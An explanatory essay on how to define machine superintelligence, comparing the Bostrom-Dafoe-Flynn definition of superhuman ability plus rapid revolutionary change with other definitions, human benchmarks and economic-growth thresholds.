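# Defining advanced AI by superhuman ability and rapid, revolutionary change

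## What the definition says and where it came from

Machine superintelligence is artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds humans in cognitive ability. Many definitions consider only cognitive ability, but some also require that the AI be able to transform technology and the economy quickly. Anyone who wants to forecast, regulate or plan for advanced AI has to decide whether to use a combined definition, which includes both requirements.

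The model for this kind of definition comes from Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020). *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* defines machine superintelligence as "general artificial intelligence greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" that is also "capable of bringing about revolutionary technological and economic advances". These advances must reach "a very wide range of sectors" and happen on timescales "much shorter" than is usual for "contemporary civilization". The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote the paper with Allan Dafoe and Carrick Flynn at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They released a first version in 2016, had revised it by 2018 and published it as a book chapter in 2020.

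The definition has six elements. The ability condition requires the AI to be general and to greatly outstrip humans. The change condition requires advances that are revolutionary, in both technology and the economy, and that spread across a very wide range of sectors. The speed condition requires this to happen within a short timescale. The sixth element is the phrase "capable of", which is easy to overlook and connects the AI to the advances and their speed.

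### The six elements

The word "general" excludes systems that beat humans at only one thing, such as a chess program. It also links the definition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that roughly matches human performance across most cognitive tasks. Machine superintelligence starts well above that level.

"Greatly outstripping" means that an AI slightly better than people at everything would not qualify. Bostrom and his co-authors gave no measure of "greatly", and they did not say whether the comparison is with an average adult, the best expert in each field or a whole institution. The comparison covers only cognitive capacities, so strictly the AI need not be able to do manual work. In the scenario they describe alongside the definition, cheap machines replace almost all human labor except where customers insist on work done by hand, but the definition itself requires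 neither low cost nor manual ability. An AI that was very expensive to run might satisfy the ability condition but fail the change condition because of its cost alone.

The words "capable of" mean that a system could meet the definition before it has changed anything, even while locked in a laboratory. That is useful for anyone who wants to act before the revolution. But capability always depends on circumstances, and the definition doesn't specify any. For example, an AI may be able to remake the energy industry only if governments let it build power stations.

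The advances must be both technological and economic. An AI that solved many open problems in pure mathematics would revolutionize mathematics but might produce very little economic growth. An AI that took over clerical work with existing methods might raise output considerably without much new technology. The advances must also span a range of sectors, and the paper's examples are medicine and health, transportation, energy, education and environmental sustainability. An AI that transformed only drug discovery would not meet the definition.

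The speed condition is also relative, measured against contemporary civilization. If ordinary progress speeds up, partly because of AI, a pace that would once have met the condition may no longer do so. The definition gives no number, though its authors thought economic growth rates might plausibly rise by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The definition joins its conditions with "and", so an AI must meet all of them. A machine that outthinks every living scientist would not qualify if drug trials, building permits and factory construction still took as long as they did before, because there would be no rapid revolution. A thousand specialized systems that together took over most paid work would not qualify either, because no single intellect behind that revolution would be superhuman.

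Bostrom and colleagues did not discuss such cases, probably because in their scenario the first condition leads to the others. Cheap general machines take over nearly all labor, including scientific research. Early superintelligent systems quickly build more advanced ones, which may start an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating as systems build better systems. Faster AI progress then drives progress in other technologies, and growth rises. Each of these steps is a claim about the world that someone could reject and still understand the definition.

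### What the authors used it for

The paper does not argue that machine superintelligence is likely. It lists the possible arrival of superintelligence this century among its assumptions, and invites readers who think some claim is mistaken to treat the analysis as an intellectual exercise. A footnote cites surveys of machine learning researchers in which the majority view was that human-level machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive by 2050 or 2060, with a 75% chance of superintelligence within 30 years after that. The abstract of the 2016 version, *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, made a slightly stronger claim, that superintelligence "could plausibly be developed in the coming decades or century". *(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's comparison of the two versions, reports significant rewriting in the opening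 section.

The authors used the assumption to look for policy advice that did not depend on a choice of political philosophy. Suppose a reader gives some weight *X* to economic equality, and let *Y* be the special circumstances of a world on its way to superintelligence. The authors looked for a function *f* that takes *X* and returns the weight that reader should give to equality under *Y*. A socialist and a libertarian start from very different values of *X*, but *f* might still move both in the same direction. The authors called this a "vector field" approach, after the mathematical object that assigns an arrow to every point in a space. It works only if *f* is fairly simple. They noted that if every ideology needed its own answer, *f* would be just a lookup table. They thought they had found enough of a pattern to group the results under efficiency, allocation, population and process.

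This largely explains the loose wording. For the special circumstances *Y*, the authors needed a scenario so far from normal that readers of any politics would agree that the usual priorities might change. "Greatly", "revolutionary" and "much shorter" suit that purpose. The paper never addresses whether an actual system falls just inside or just outside the line. An official who has to decide whether a company's new model is a superintelligence would face that question at once and get very little help from those words.

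### Superhuman intellect, from Turing to Bostrom

The ability condition has the longer history. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early arguments, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 remark that thinking machines would not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, the statistician I. J. Good (1962) proposed a way this might happen. Engineers would begin with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

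Good wrote that at that stage there would "unquestionably be an explosive development in science", and explained in a note that "explosive" meant far faster than ever before in any science. He expected medicine to make giant strides every month. He guessed that this stage would come in 1978.

Superhuman machines and very rapid advances already appear together in 1962. Good also saw that large changes could happen without a superhuman intellect. Even if machine intelligence had a ceiling, he thought, machines good for little more than retrieving information would "almost certainly transform both scientific research and trading methods". At the end of the same essay, the book's editor raised the opposite possibility in brackets, that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good AI would need a very long time to make headway.

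The version that later writers quote came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a line reproduced on the website organism.earth, he added that this would transform society "in an unimaginable way". The definition itself covers only intellect, and the explosion and the transformation are predictions about what would happen once a machine met it.

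In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge compared the speed of three ways of solving problems. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows. Humans can simulate possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge argued that machines running the same kind of simulation at much higher speeds would make a break with the human past as large as the break between humans and other animals. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

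Vinge also insisted that the singularity required superhuman intellect as well as fast change. He quoted the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam's account of a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards "some essential singularity" in human history, but objected that von Neumann still seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress. Without superhuman intellect, Vinge thought, there would only be a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed. This puts him closer than Good to the combined definition, since he considered both a superhuman mind and runaway progress necessary for the event itself.

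Bostrom's own earlier definitions leave out the economy. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains" in nearly all fields, including social skills, wisdom and scientific creativity. It could be a digital computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and do much worse than one human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

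That exclusion is harder to apply to AI than to companies, because many copies of an AI can work as one. Good had already remarked that if machines communicated closely enough, whether to call them one machine or several would be "a matter of definition". The later definition by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn is narrower than the 1998 one because it covers only artificial intelligence, and it has no rule about groups.

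In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom shortened the definition to an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every domain of interest. This is what superintelligence usually means today, and many bills and reports call it artificial superintelligence (ASI). The definition only requires ability, so an AI could meet it on the day its developers finished it, before it had affected anyone.

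### AI on the scale of the industrial revolution

Other writers started from AI's effects. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) cites the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon, who in 1965 expected computers to be able to take over any human function in an organization. Simon discussed this in purely economic terms, without requiring that the machine resemble a person.

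The established term for this approach is transformative AI. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, needed a way to judge how important AI might be as a cause, compared with everything else the organization could fund. He considered how many people a development would affect and how deeply, and identified the agricultural and industrial revolutions as the most significant developments in history. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) therefore defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" either revolution. Open Philanthropy later published a note to stress how large a change this meant, since people also call much smaller things transformative, or speak of a "4th industrial revolution".

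Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of three ways. AI systems could do everything that human scientists do in developing some technology that drives such a transition. They could perform the tasks behind most of the world's jobs or wages, at about the cost of human labor. Or an AI-centered technology, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, could itself drive the transition.

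He meant the term to be mostly less restrictive than AGI or superintelligence. Most AI that met those definitions would probably also be transformative, but AI could be transformative while lacking many human abilities. One of his examples is a system that speeds up science as much as the Scientific Revolution did by reading the scientific literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments. Another is a large advance in surveillance, though he thought whether that counted would depend on the details. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn's definition would exclude both unless the system was also general and far beyond human ability.

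Karnofsky's wording has no speed condition either. The industrial revolution took generations, and an AI transition that took as long could still be comparable to it. The speed condition comes from predictions by the older writers. Good expected explosive progress once machines could design machines, and Vinge expected the same of any greater-than-human mind. The combined definition makes this prediction a requirement, so a superhuman AI that could bring about a revolution only as slowly as the industrial revolution would not be a machine superintelligence in this sense.

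### Three purposes for a definition

Matthijs Maas, a researcher on AI law and governance, has made the broadest survey of such terms. His *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* (2023) collects 101 definitions of 69 terms and groups them by whether they describe the form of the AI, the technical pathway towards it, its effects on society, or a critical capability that would make it dangerous or otherwise decisive. The definition by Bostrom and his co-authors appears in two of these groups with the same wording. It is listed with superintelligence under form and with transformative AI under societal impact, and Maas labels it "form and impact".

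He advises against looking for one best definition and instead asks what people want a definition for. He names three purposes: to build AI, to study it and to regulate it.

People who build AI need a description of what they are trying to make. Maas thinks that definitions by form suit them and that definitions by impact may not. An engineer can test whether a model reasons better than last year's, but can't test in a laboratory whether it could revolutionize transportation.

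People who study AI's place in society are mainly interested in its effects. Bostrom and his co-authors are among them, and their definition suited their work, but it would be less useful to a labor economist. As Maas notes, systems that are not fully general can have large effects, so an economist who waited for AI that greatly outperformed humans might miss most of the job losses.

Regulators make the hardest demands of a definition. Maas takes several from the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, who says a legal definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. Others want it to be clear before deployment, and ideally before development, whether a given model falls under the rule. The combined definition has the problems of both the types it combines. Definitions by form lead to disputes over how to measure generality or human-likeness.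 With definitions by impact, regulators may be able to tell whether an AI qualifies only in retrospect, once it has spread through the economy. The words "capable of" would in principle allow an earlier judgment, but that requires a test for the capability, which the definition does not supply. Maas himself thinks definitions by critical capability are the most promising basis for regulation, though many need more work.

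He also describes how people can comply with a rule's wording while defeating its purpose. The drafters of the Outer Space Treaty in the 1960s wanted to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space, so they banned placing them "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a system that could send nuclear weapons through space without technically putting them into orbit. A law that copied the combined definition word for word would leave room for similar moves. The developer of a vastly superhuman system could reply that it could not revolutionize more than two or three industries, and the owner of a large fleet of specialized systems could reply that none of them was general.

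## Choosing the human standard the AI must exceed

Such maneuvers are possible largely because the ability condition compares the AI with "the cognitive capacities of humans" without specifying the terms of the comparison. A drafter has to decide which humans the AI must beat, on which tasks and by how much. The drafter must also decide whether an AI can qualify by being faster or more numerous than people, or only by thinking better. Allan Dafoe, who wrote the model definition with two others, has since co-written several Google DeepMind papers on these questions, and those papers don't all use the same standard.

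### Which humans

The lowest standard in common use is an ordinary adult. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses AGI for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard a little higher, at "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It leaves out the combined knowledge and skill of all educated people because its purpose is to define human-level AI.

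In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose giving the same tests, with the same instructions and tools, to the AI and to a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. They would then calculate the percentage of the sample that the AI outperforms.

Requiring an AI to "greatly" exceed the median adult creates a problem. A competent tax lawyer already greatly outperforms the median adult at tax law, so an AI with ordinary professional skill in every field would meet the requirement almost everywhere, even though half the professionals in each field still did better work. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a system would arguably be a form of superintelligence, but they place it between their AGI and their ASI.

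One remedy is to compare the AI only with people who have the relevant skill, as Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI scale does (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023, *Position: Levels of AGI*). An AI is Competent if it reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, Expert at the 90th, Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") at the 99th, and Superhuman if it outperforms everyone. A general system at the Superhuman level is an ASI.

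On this scale, the comparison group changes with the task. For writing in English, the group is everyone literate and fluent in the language, so a median professional writer ranks high. For reading brain scans, the group is mostly radiologists, so a median radiologist ranks in the middle. Median professional skill could therefore count as Expert in writing but only Competent in radiology. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a critique of AGI definitions, also finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs to be specified further.

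A stricter standard is the best human. Good's ultraintelligent machine had to surpass "any man however clever". In 2010, the philosopher David Chalmers used "AI+" for an AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, an October 2025 open letter calling for a prohibition, describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". It is hard to dispute that an AI meeting this standard is superhuman, since nobody can point to a person who does better.

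But it is also hard to show that an AI has met this standard. A random sample of a thousand adults will almost certainly contain none of the world's best mathematicians. Burnell and colleagues considered requiring the AI to match the top scorer in the sample, but noted that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. They used the 99th percentile instead, and warned that even a very good sample would probably miss part of the human range.

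Beating the best person in each field is also a much higher standard than beating any one person. Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed top experts on essentially all human cognitive tasks, and points out that no single human has this kind of intelligence, though a large collection of top experts would. This definition is far more demanding than the one Hendrycks and his co-authors use for AGI, and is close to what other writers call superintelligence.

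The highest standard is a large organization. Genewein and colleagues say that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. They picture the best group anyone could recruit from the whole human population, whether it succeeds through one brilliant member or through numbers. The group has only the technology of 2010, because without a fixed date the standard would keep rising as people got better tools. In the extreme case, humans could match ASI at anything by building an ASI and using it.

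This bar suits a combined definition better than the others do. Organizations of experts already produce most technological progress, so an AI that only outperforms individuals might add little to it. One that outperforms whole research fields could plausibly bring a revolution. But nobody can run the test, because the ten-year group is hypothetical. A safety rule with this bar would also leave out an AI that was better than every individual human but not better than a research field. The best expert in each field is probably a better bar for such a rule, even though people may disagree about who that is.

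### Which tasks

Most writers restrict the comparison to cognitive tasks, meaning non-physical ones. Morris and colleagues treat physical skills as optional, though having them makes a system more general. But they do require metacognitive skills, such as learning a new task or knowing when to ask for help, because nobody can train a system in advance for everything it will encounter.

The strictest option is to require superiority on all cognitive tasks. This prevents a system with a serious gap from qualifying because its other abilities are strong. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of an AI that scores 90% on their scale but would have a form of amnesia, because it scores zero on storing long-term memories. Taken literally, though, "all" would let a developer escape the definition by finding one odd puzzle that the AI fails. Bostrom's 2014 definition avoids this with the phrase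 "virtually every domain", and the October 2025 statement with "essentially all".

"Most" is looser and could mean anything from 51% upwards. The share also depends on how someone counts the tasks, since "write a contract" could be one task or thirty. Morris and colleagues thought the required share should be very high but probably below 100%, because individual people's abilities are uneven too and we still call them generally intelligent. They declined to name a figure. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected that this framework recognizes only "narrow" and "general" systems. They proposed five levels of generality, distinguishing mastery of a majority of task domains from mastery of all of them.

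*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release for the Future of Life Institute's campaign, defines superintelligence as AI capable of outperforming all humans "at most cognitive tasks". The statement it announces requires AI to "significantly" outperform all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks. An AI that narrowly beat everyone at 60% of cognitive tasks would therefore be a superintelligence under the press release's definition but not under the statement's.

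A third approach counts only economically valuable work. In OpenAI's 2018 charter, AGI means systems that are highly autonomous and "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *AGI*, a briefing by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, defines the term as AI that can do nearly all non-physical work as well as an expert, including complex projects that take months. These definitions are easier to apply than ones about "cognition" because employment statistics already list jobs and the wages that can be used to weight them.

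There are several objections to using economic value as the standard. Morris and colleagues note that some abilities, such as artistic creativity and emotional intelligence, may have no clear economic value. The law or public opinion may also prevent an AI from doing valuable work that it is able to do. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone generates billions of dollars without being intelligent. Wages are also a poor guide to danger, since few employers pay for deception or for designing pathogens.

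Measuring ability by economic value creates a further problem for a combined definition, because the change condition already covers economic effects. The two conditions would overlap, and a set of specialized systems that took over most paid work could come close to meeting both. Basing the ability condition on cognitive tasks of every kind, paid or not, keeps the two conditions distinct.

### How much "greatly" requires

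Nearly every definition uses an adverb to express how far AI must exceed the human standard. Good wrote "far surpass" and Bostrom "greatly exceeds". In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) says that AGI matches human performance at all tasks and superintelligence goes "far beyond" it. *Levels of AGI* requires no margin, so an AI that slightly outperforms the best human on each of a wide range of tasks is an ASI.

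Chalmers tried to describe the size of the gap by defining "AI++" as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He clearly meant an enormous gap, but there is no single test on which to score a mouse, a physicist and an AI.

Percentiles don't help either, because they stop at 100. Above that level, a drafter has to use the task's own units, such as a chess rating, the error in a forecast or the time taken to find a software bug. On some tasks, a large margin is impossible. A careful adult never loses at tic-tac-toe, so no machine can play much better. A workable definition would require a large margin only where better performance is possible.

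Genewein and colleagues express the margin in numbers of people and years instead of with an adverb. Their ASI should outperform the tens of thousands of experts it is compared with and finish the work at least about ten times faster. The figures are rough, offered to give the idea "a bit more flavor", but they are specific enough that two people could disagree about whether a given system meets them.

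### A universal scale

*Universal Intelligence* (2007), by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, proposes a single scale for humans and machines. It defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any task that sends the agent observations and rewards. In one example, a player guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show and keeps the coins if the guess is correct. An intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change its guesses.

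The agent's score is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in μ. *K* is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The score adds up how well the agent would do at every computable task, with simpler tasks counting for more. Each extra bit of complexity halves a task's weight, so a task that needs 20 more bits than another counts about a millionth as much.

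Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should predict 10, although a complicated polynomial also fits and gives 58.

The measure captures the "general" in "general artificial intelligence" very well. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score. It would earn high rewards at chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. A crude program that only remembers which actions have earned rewards before would score higher, because it can exploit simple patterns almost anywhere.

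Nobody can calculate it, however, because being sure of *K* requires showing that no shorter program describes the same environment. Some of the shorter programs will run for a very long time, and no general method can tell which of them will eventually stop. The sum also covers infinitely many environments, so a practical test could only sample them.

The scale also lacks a human score to compare against. Legg and Hutter didn't know how well people would do in complex environments, since much of the brain is specialized for handling information from human senses. They wondered whether some machine learning algorithms might already score about as well as people. If so, the scale would be an odd way to define superintelligence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weighting. A drafter might object more simply that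 the weights have nothing to do with how much people care about a task.

Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score only as background. They take from it the idea that intelligence is a continuum, and conclude that they don't need precise thresholds for AGI and ASI for their own purpose. They also suggest that one could limit the tasks to those of current and future human interest, though a hard limit would invalidate many of the theory's mathematical guarantees. A research agenda can do without precise thresholds, but a law would still need to draw a line somewhere on the continuum.

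### Speed, copies and coordination

In his 2014 book, Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. *Speed superintelligence* (by Pablo) and *Quality superintelligence* (by Pablo and Leo), both entries on the Effective Altruism Forum, summarize two of them. A speed superintelligence can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, so it might solve problems that humans could not solve in any amount of time. The third form, a collective superintelligence, is a large number of smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. It works best on tasks that can be divided into parts.

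Whether speed, numbers and quality of thought should all count is probably the drafter's most important choice, because AI has such an advantage in the first two. Genewein and colleagues point out that a developer can copy an AI and everything it has learned, pause it, restart it, and share one copy's experience with the rest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, includes all three in his definition of "powerful AI". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he describes millions of copies that each work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He also requires the model to be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields.

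The main argument against counting speed and copies is that whether a model qualifies as a superintelligence would then depend on hardware. The same model might be a superintelligence in a large data center and an ordinary assistant on a single computer, and its owner could make it a superintelligence by buying more chips. Burnell and colleagues leave speed out of their ten cognitive faculties partly because it depends on hardware and networks as well as on thinking, though they would still measure it. Hendrycks and colleagues make speed at simple tasks one of their ten components, worth 10% of the total.

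There is a similar dispute over tools. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including any software the developer has built around the model, because that is what people will use. They admit this is a little like concluding a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

A combined definition should count an AI's speed, number of copies and tools, because how much technological change it can cause depends on how much work it gets done. But the definition must then specify the resources available to the AI. For example, it could assess the system as its developer can run it on the computers the developer controls. Otherwise, the same model could meet the definition with some resources but not with others.

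### A million ordinary experts

Imagine an AI that matches the quality of the median professional's work in every field. Its owner runs a million copies, each at 50 times human speed.

In one calendar year, the copies do 50 million years of expert work, even if they keep human working hours. If the group in *From AGI to ASI* consists of 50,000 experts, it does 500,000 years of work in ten years. The copies could do that much in under four days if the work divided perfectly, but some steps have to wait for others. If the problem involves a chain of steps that takes people the full ten years, the copies need at least 73 days, however many there are. That is still well within the one year that a tenfold speedup allows, though laboratory experiments could take much longer.

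It is harder to tell whether the work would be good enough. Suppose the problem needs an idea that only one expert in 10,000 would have. The human group probably includes about five such people, but the AI has a million copies of the same median expert, and possibly none of them would think of it. In mathematics or programming, where answers are often quick to check, the copies could make up for this by trying a huge number of approaches. It is less clear that they could write a great novel this way, since a median critic would have to recognize it among all the attempts.

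The table shows how the definitions apply to this system. The fourth column is for a single copy running at human speed, so only quality of thought counts.

| Definition | Human standard and tasks | Margin | One copy at human speed | A million copies at 50 times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, ultraintelligent machine | Any person, all intellectual activities | "Far surpass" | No | Only where time and numbers can replace talent |
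| Bostrom (2014), superintelligence | Humans, virtually every domain | "Greatly exceeds" | Only if "humans" means average people | Probably, as a speed and collective superintelligence |
| Chalmers, AI+ | The most intelligent human | Any | No | Doubtful |
| Chalmers, AI++ | The most intelligent human | As large as the gap from mouse to human | No | No |
| Morris and colleagues, ASI | Every human, a wide range of non-physical tasks | Any | No | Only where time and numbers can replace talent |
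| Future of Life Institute, superintelligence | All humans, essentially all cognitive tasks | "Significantly" | No | Only where time and numbers can replace talent |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, AGI | A well-educated adult, ten cognitive areas | None, matching is enough | Yes | Yes |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years, virtually all tasks | Better, and about ten times faster | No | In quantity and speed, but perhaps not on problems that need rare talent |

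Amodei's definition is not in the table, but the example would meet his requirement for speed, roughly meet the one for number of copies, and fail the one about Nobel Prize winners. Still, 50 million years of competent work every year could plausibly transform many industries. A drafter who wants a definition to cover such a system can't rely on "greatly outstripping the cognitive capacities of humans" and has to state that the capacities include those of all the copies working together.

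### Uneven abilities

So far the example has assumed that the AI is equally good at everything. Real systems aren't, and some critics think this undermines the comparison. *Keep the Future Human* argues that there is no "human level", because people differ enormously in any given ability. AIs also have a different mix of abilities from humans, so an AI will be far better than people at some things while still much worse at others. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* calls the company's systems "spikey", able to beat the smartest humans in some very hard competitions but with serious weaknesses.

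The 2025 scores from Hendrycks and colleagues are out of date, but they show how uneven a model's abilities can be. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and none for storing long-term memories. Strengths can also hide weaknesses. Developers made up for the missing memory by letting models take in very long documents at once. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this an expensive workaround that would fail on tasks needing weeks of accumulated context.

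Because AI's abilities are uneven, it may never pass through a stage of being roughly human. Genewein and colleagues expect that the first AI to reach the median human level on most tasks will already be superhuman on many of them. An AI could also transform several industries and still, because of one lasting weakness, not meet any definition that requires superiority at everything.

The usual reply is to set a threshold for each domain. Burnell and colleagues divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition, and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these. They would report a profile across all ten, and they distinguish an AI that beats the median person on every faculty from one that reaches the 99th percentile on every faculty.

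Both standards are harder to meet than they sound. If the faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all ten, and one in 10²⁰ would be in the top 1% in all ten. Human abilities tend to be correlated, so the true proportions are higher. An AI in the top 1% on everything would still be a better all-rounder than almost anyone alive, but it might lose to the leading specialist in every field.

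Domain thresholds are also useful for safety. Morris and colleagues warn that an AI that became strong in chemical engineering before ethical reasoning might be dangerous. A rule with a separate threshold for each domain could apply to the AI's chemistry ability even if its other abilities were still below their thresholds.

Choosing the domains still takes judgment. Faculties such as attention and memory suit psychologists, but a definition concerned with technology would do better to use fields such as medicine, engineering and software. Burnell and colleagues say that tests of faculties can't replace tests on real work, and that there still aren't good tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition.

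The most practical ability condition probably sets a high bar for most fields and a lower one for the rest. For example, the AI might have to clearly beat the best experts in nine fields out of ten and at least match a median professional in the tenth. An AI with one mediocre field would still qualify, but a chess program or a protein-folding system would not.

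## Choosing how large and how fast the change must be

Under a combined definition, an AI that clearly beats the best experts in nine fields out of ten must also be capable of "revolutionary" advances on timescales "much shorter" than today's to qualify. The definition gives no number for either phrase. Writers have suggested several thresholds, including growth rates, doubling times and a sum of money. These differ so much that an AI could easily meet one and fall far short of another.

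### Likeness to the industrial revolution

Karnofsky acknowledged that his comparison with the agricultural and industrial revolutions leaves much room for judgment. Part of the reason is that an AI transition could match the industrial revolution in one respect but not others. The industrial revolution made people many times richer, raised the rate at which they kept getting richer, and took about a century in Britain.

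The speed condition excludes AI that only keeps ordinary economic growth going for a century. Such AI could meet a condition based on size alone, because ordinary growth eventually adds up to a large change. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* cites the historian Ian Morris, who points out that another century of growth at 3.5% a year would make the world economy about 30 times as large. Morris thinks this would already require transformative technology, since nobody could simply produce 30 times as much of what we have now.

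Economists now often state the requirements of size and speed together. *The Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2024) describes Karnofsky's concept as a transition over a much shorter period than the earlier revolutions, although his own wording does not require this. In July 2026 the same three economists and Tom Cunningham organized a public statement, which the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) released. The statement, whose signatories include sixteen Nobel laureates, warns of a transformation larger than the industrial revolution but "unfolding over a vastly shorter time frame" (reproduced in McKendrick, 2026).

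Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, expressed the comparison as a growth rate. By her rough figures, the world economy grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. Another one from today's 2–3% would mean growth of 20–30% a year, which she used as her threshold for transformative AI.

The historical growth rates are less certain than the multiple suggests. Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth* gives a rise from 0.3% to 3%, which is also tenfold but between different rates. And it isn't obvious that a definition should copy the multiple. A drafter who copied the rise in percentage points instead would add between 0.9 and 2.7 points to today's 3%, so growth of 4–6% would be enough.

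### Irreversible change

In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone offer a test that needs no growth figures. They call a change transformative if it is practically irreversible, meaning that no motivated group could undo it with the will, knowledge and resources available once it had happened. Electricity meets this test because removing it now would disrupt healthcare and trade and very likely kill enormous numbers of people. Nuclear weapons also meet it because people now know how to make them.

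They then distinguish three levels. Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, such as education or warfare, as nuclear weapons changed warfare. Transformative AI could irreversibly change most important aspects of life, as electricity did. One sign of this would be a widespread rise in productivity. Radically transformative AI could also shift the measures of human progress and well-being as sharply as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. To show how sharp such a shift is, they plot world output and war-making capacity over about 4,000 years. Both lines bend steeply upwards at the industrial revolution, even on a logarithmic scale.

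The combined definition requires advances "across a very wide range of sectors", which excludes the narrow level. The word "revolutionary" is less clear and could mean either the middle level or the radical one. Many people would say that electricity revolutionized the economy, but this took several decades and did not change the growth rate the way industrialization had.

A change can be irreversible without being important. The paper's example of a locked-in technology is the QWERTY keyboard, patented in 1878 and still in use although many people think its layout is poor. But the irreversibility test does require the change to last, which a threshold for annual growth doesn't, because an economy can pass one in a single good year. The industrial revolution differs from other bursts of prosperity in history because growth continued.

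### Growth rates and doubling times

The most common numerical threshold comes from *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (Davidson, 2021), which defines explosive growth as 30% a year. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900.

Growth rates are easier to picture as doubling times. If output grows by a fraction *g* each year, then after *t* years it is (1 + *g*)^*t* times as large. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *t* gives the doubling time:

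$$T = \frac{\ln 2}{\ln(1+g)}$$

The same logarithms can be used to calculate an acceleration factor, which is how many years of progress, at a stated past rate, the world makes in one calendar year. If the past rate is 3% growth a year, an annual growth rate of *g* gives a factor of ln(1 + *g*) divided by ln(1.03).

| Annual growth | Doubling time | Output after one year, starting from 100 | Acceleration factor | Time to make a century of 3% growth |
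|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 103 | 1 | 100 years |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 110 | 3.2 | 31 years |
| 20% | 3.8 years | 120 | 6.2 | 16 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 130 | 8.9 | 11 years |
| 300% | 6 months | 400 | 47 | 2.1 years |
| 3,000% | 74 days | 3,100 | 116 | 10 months |

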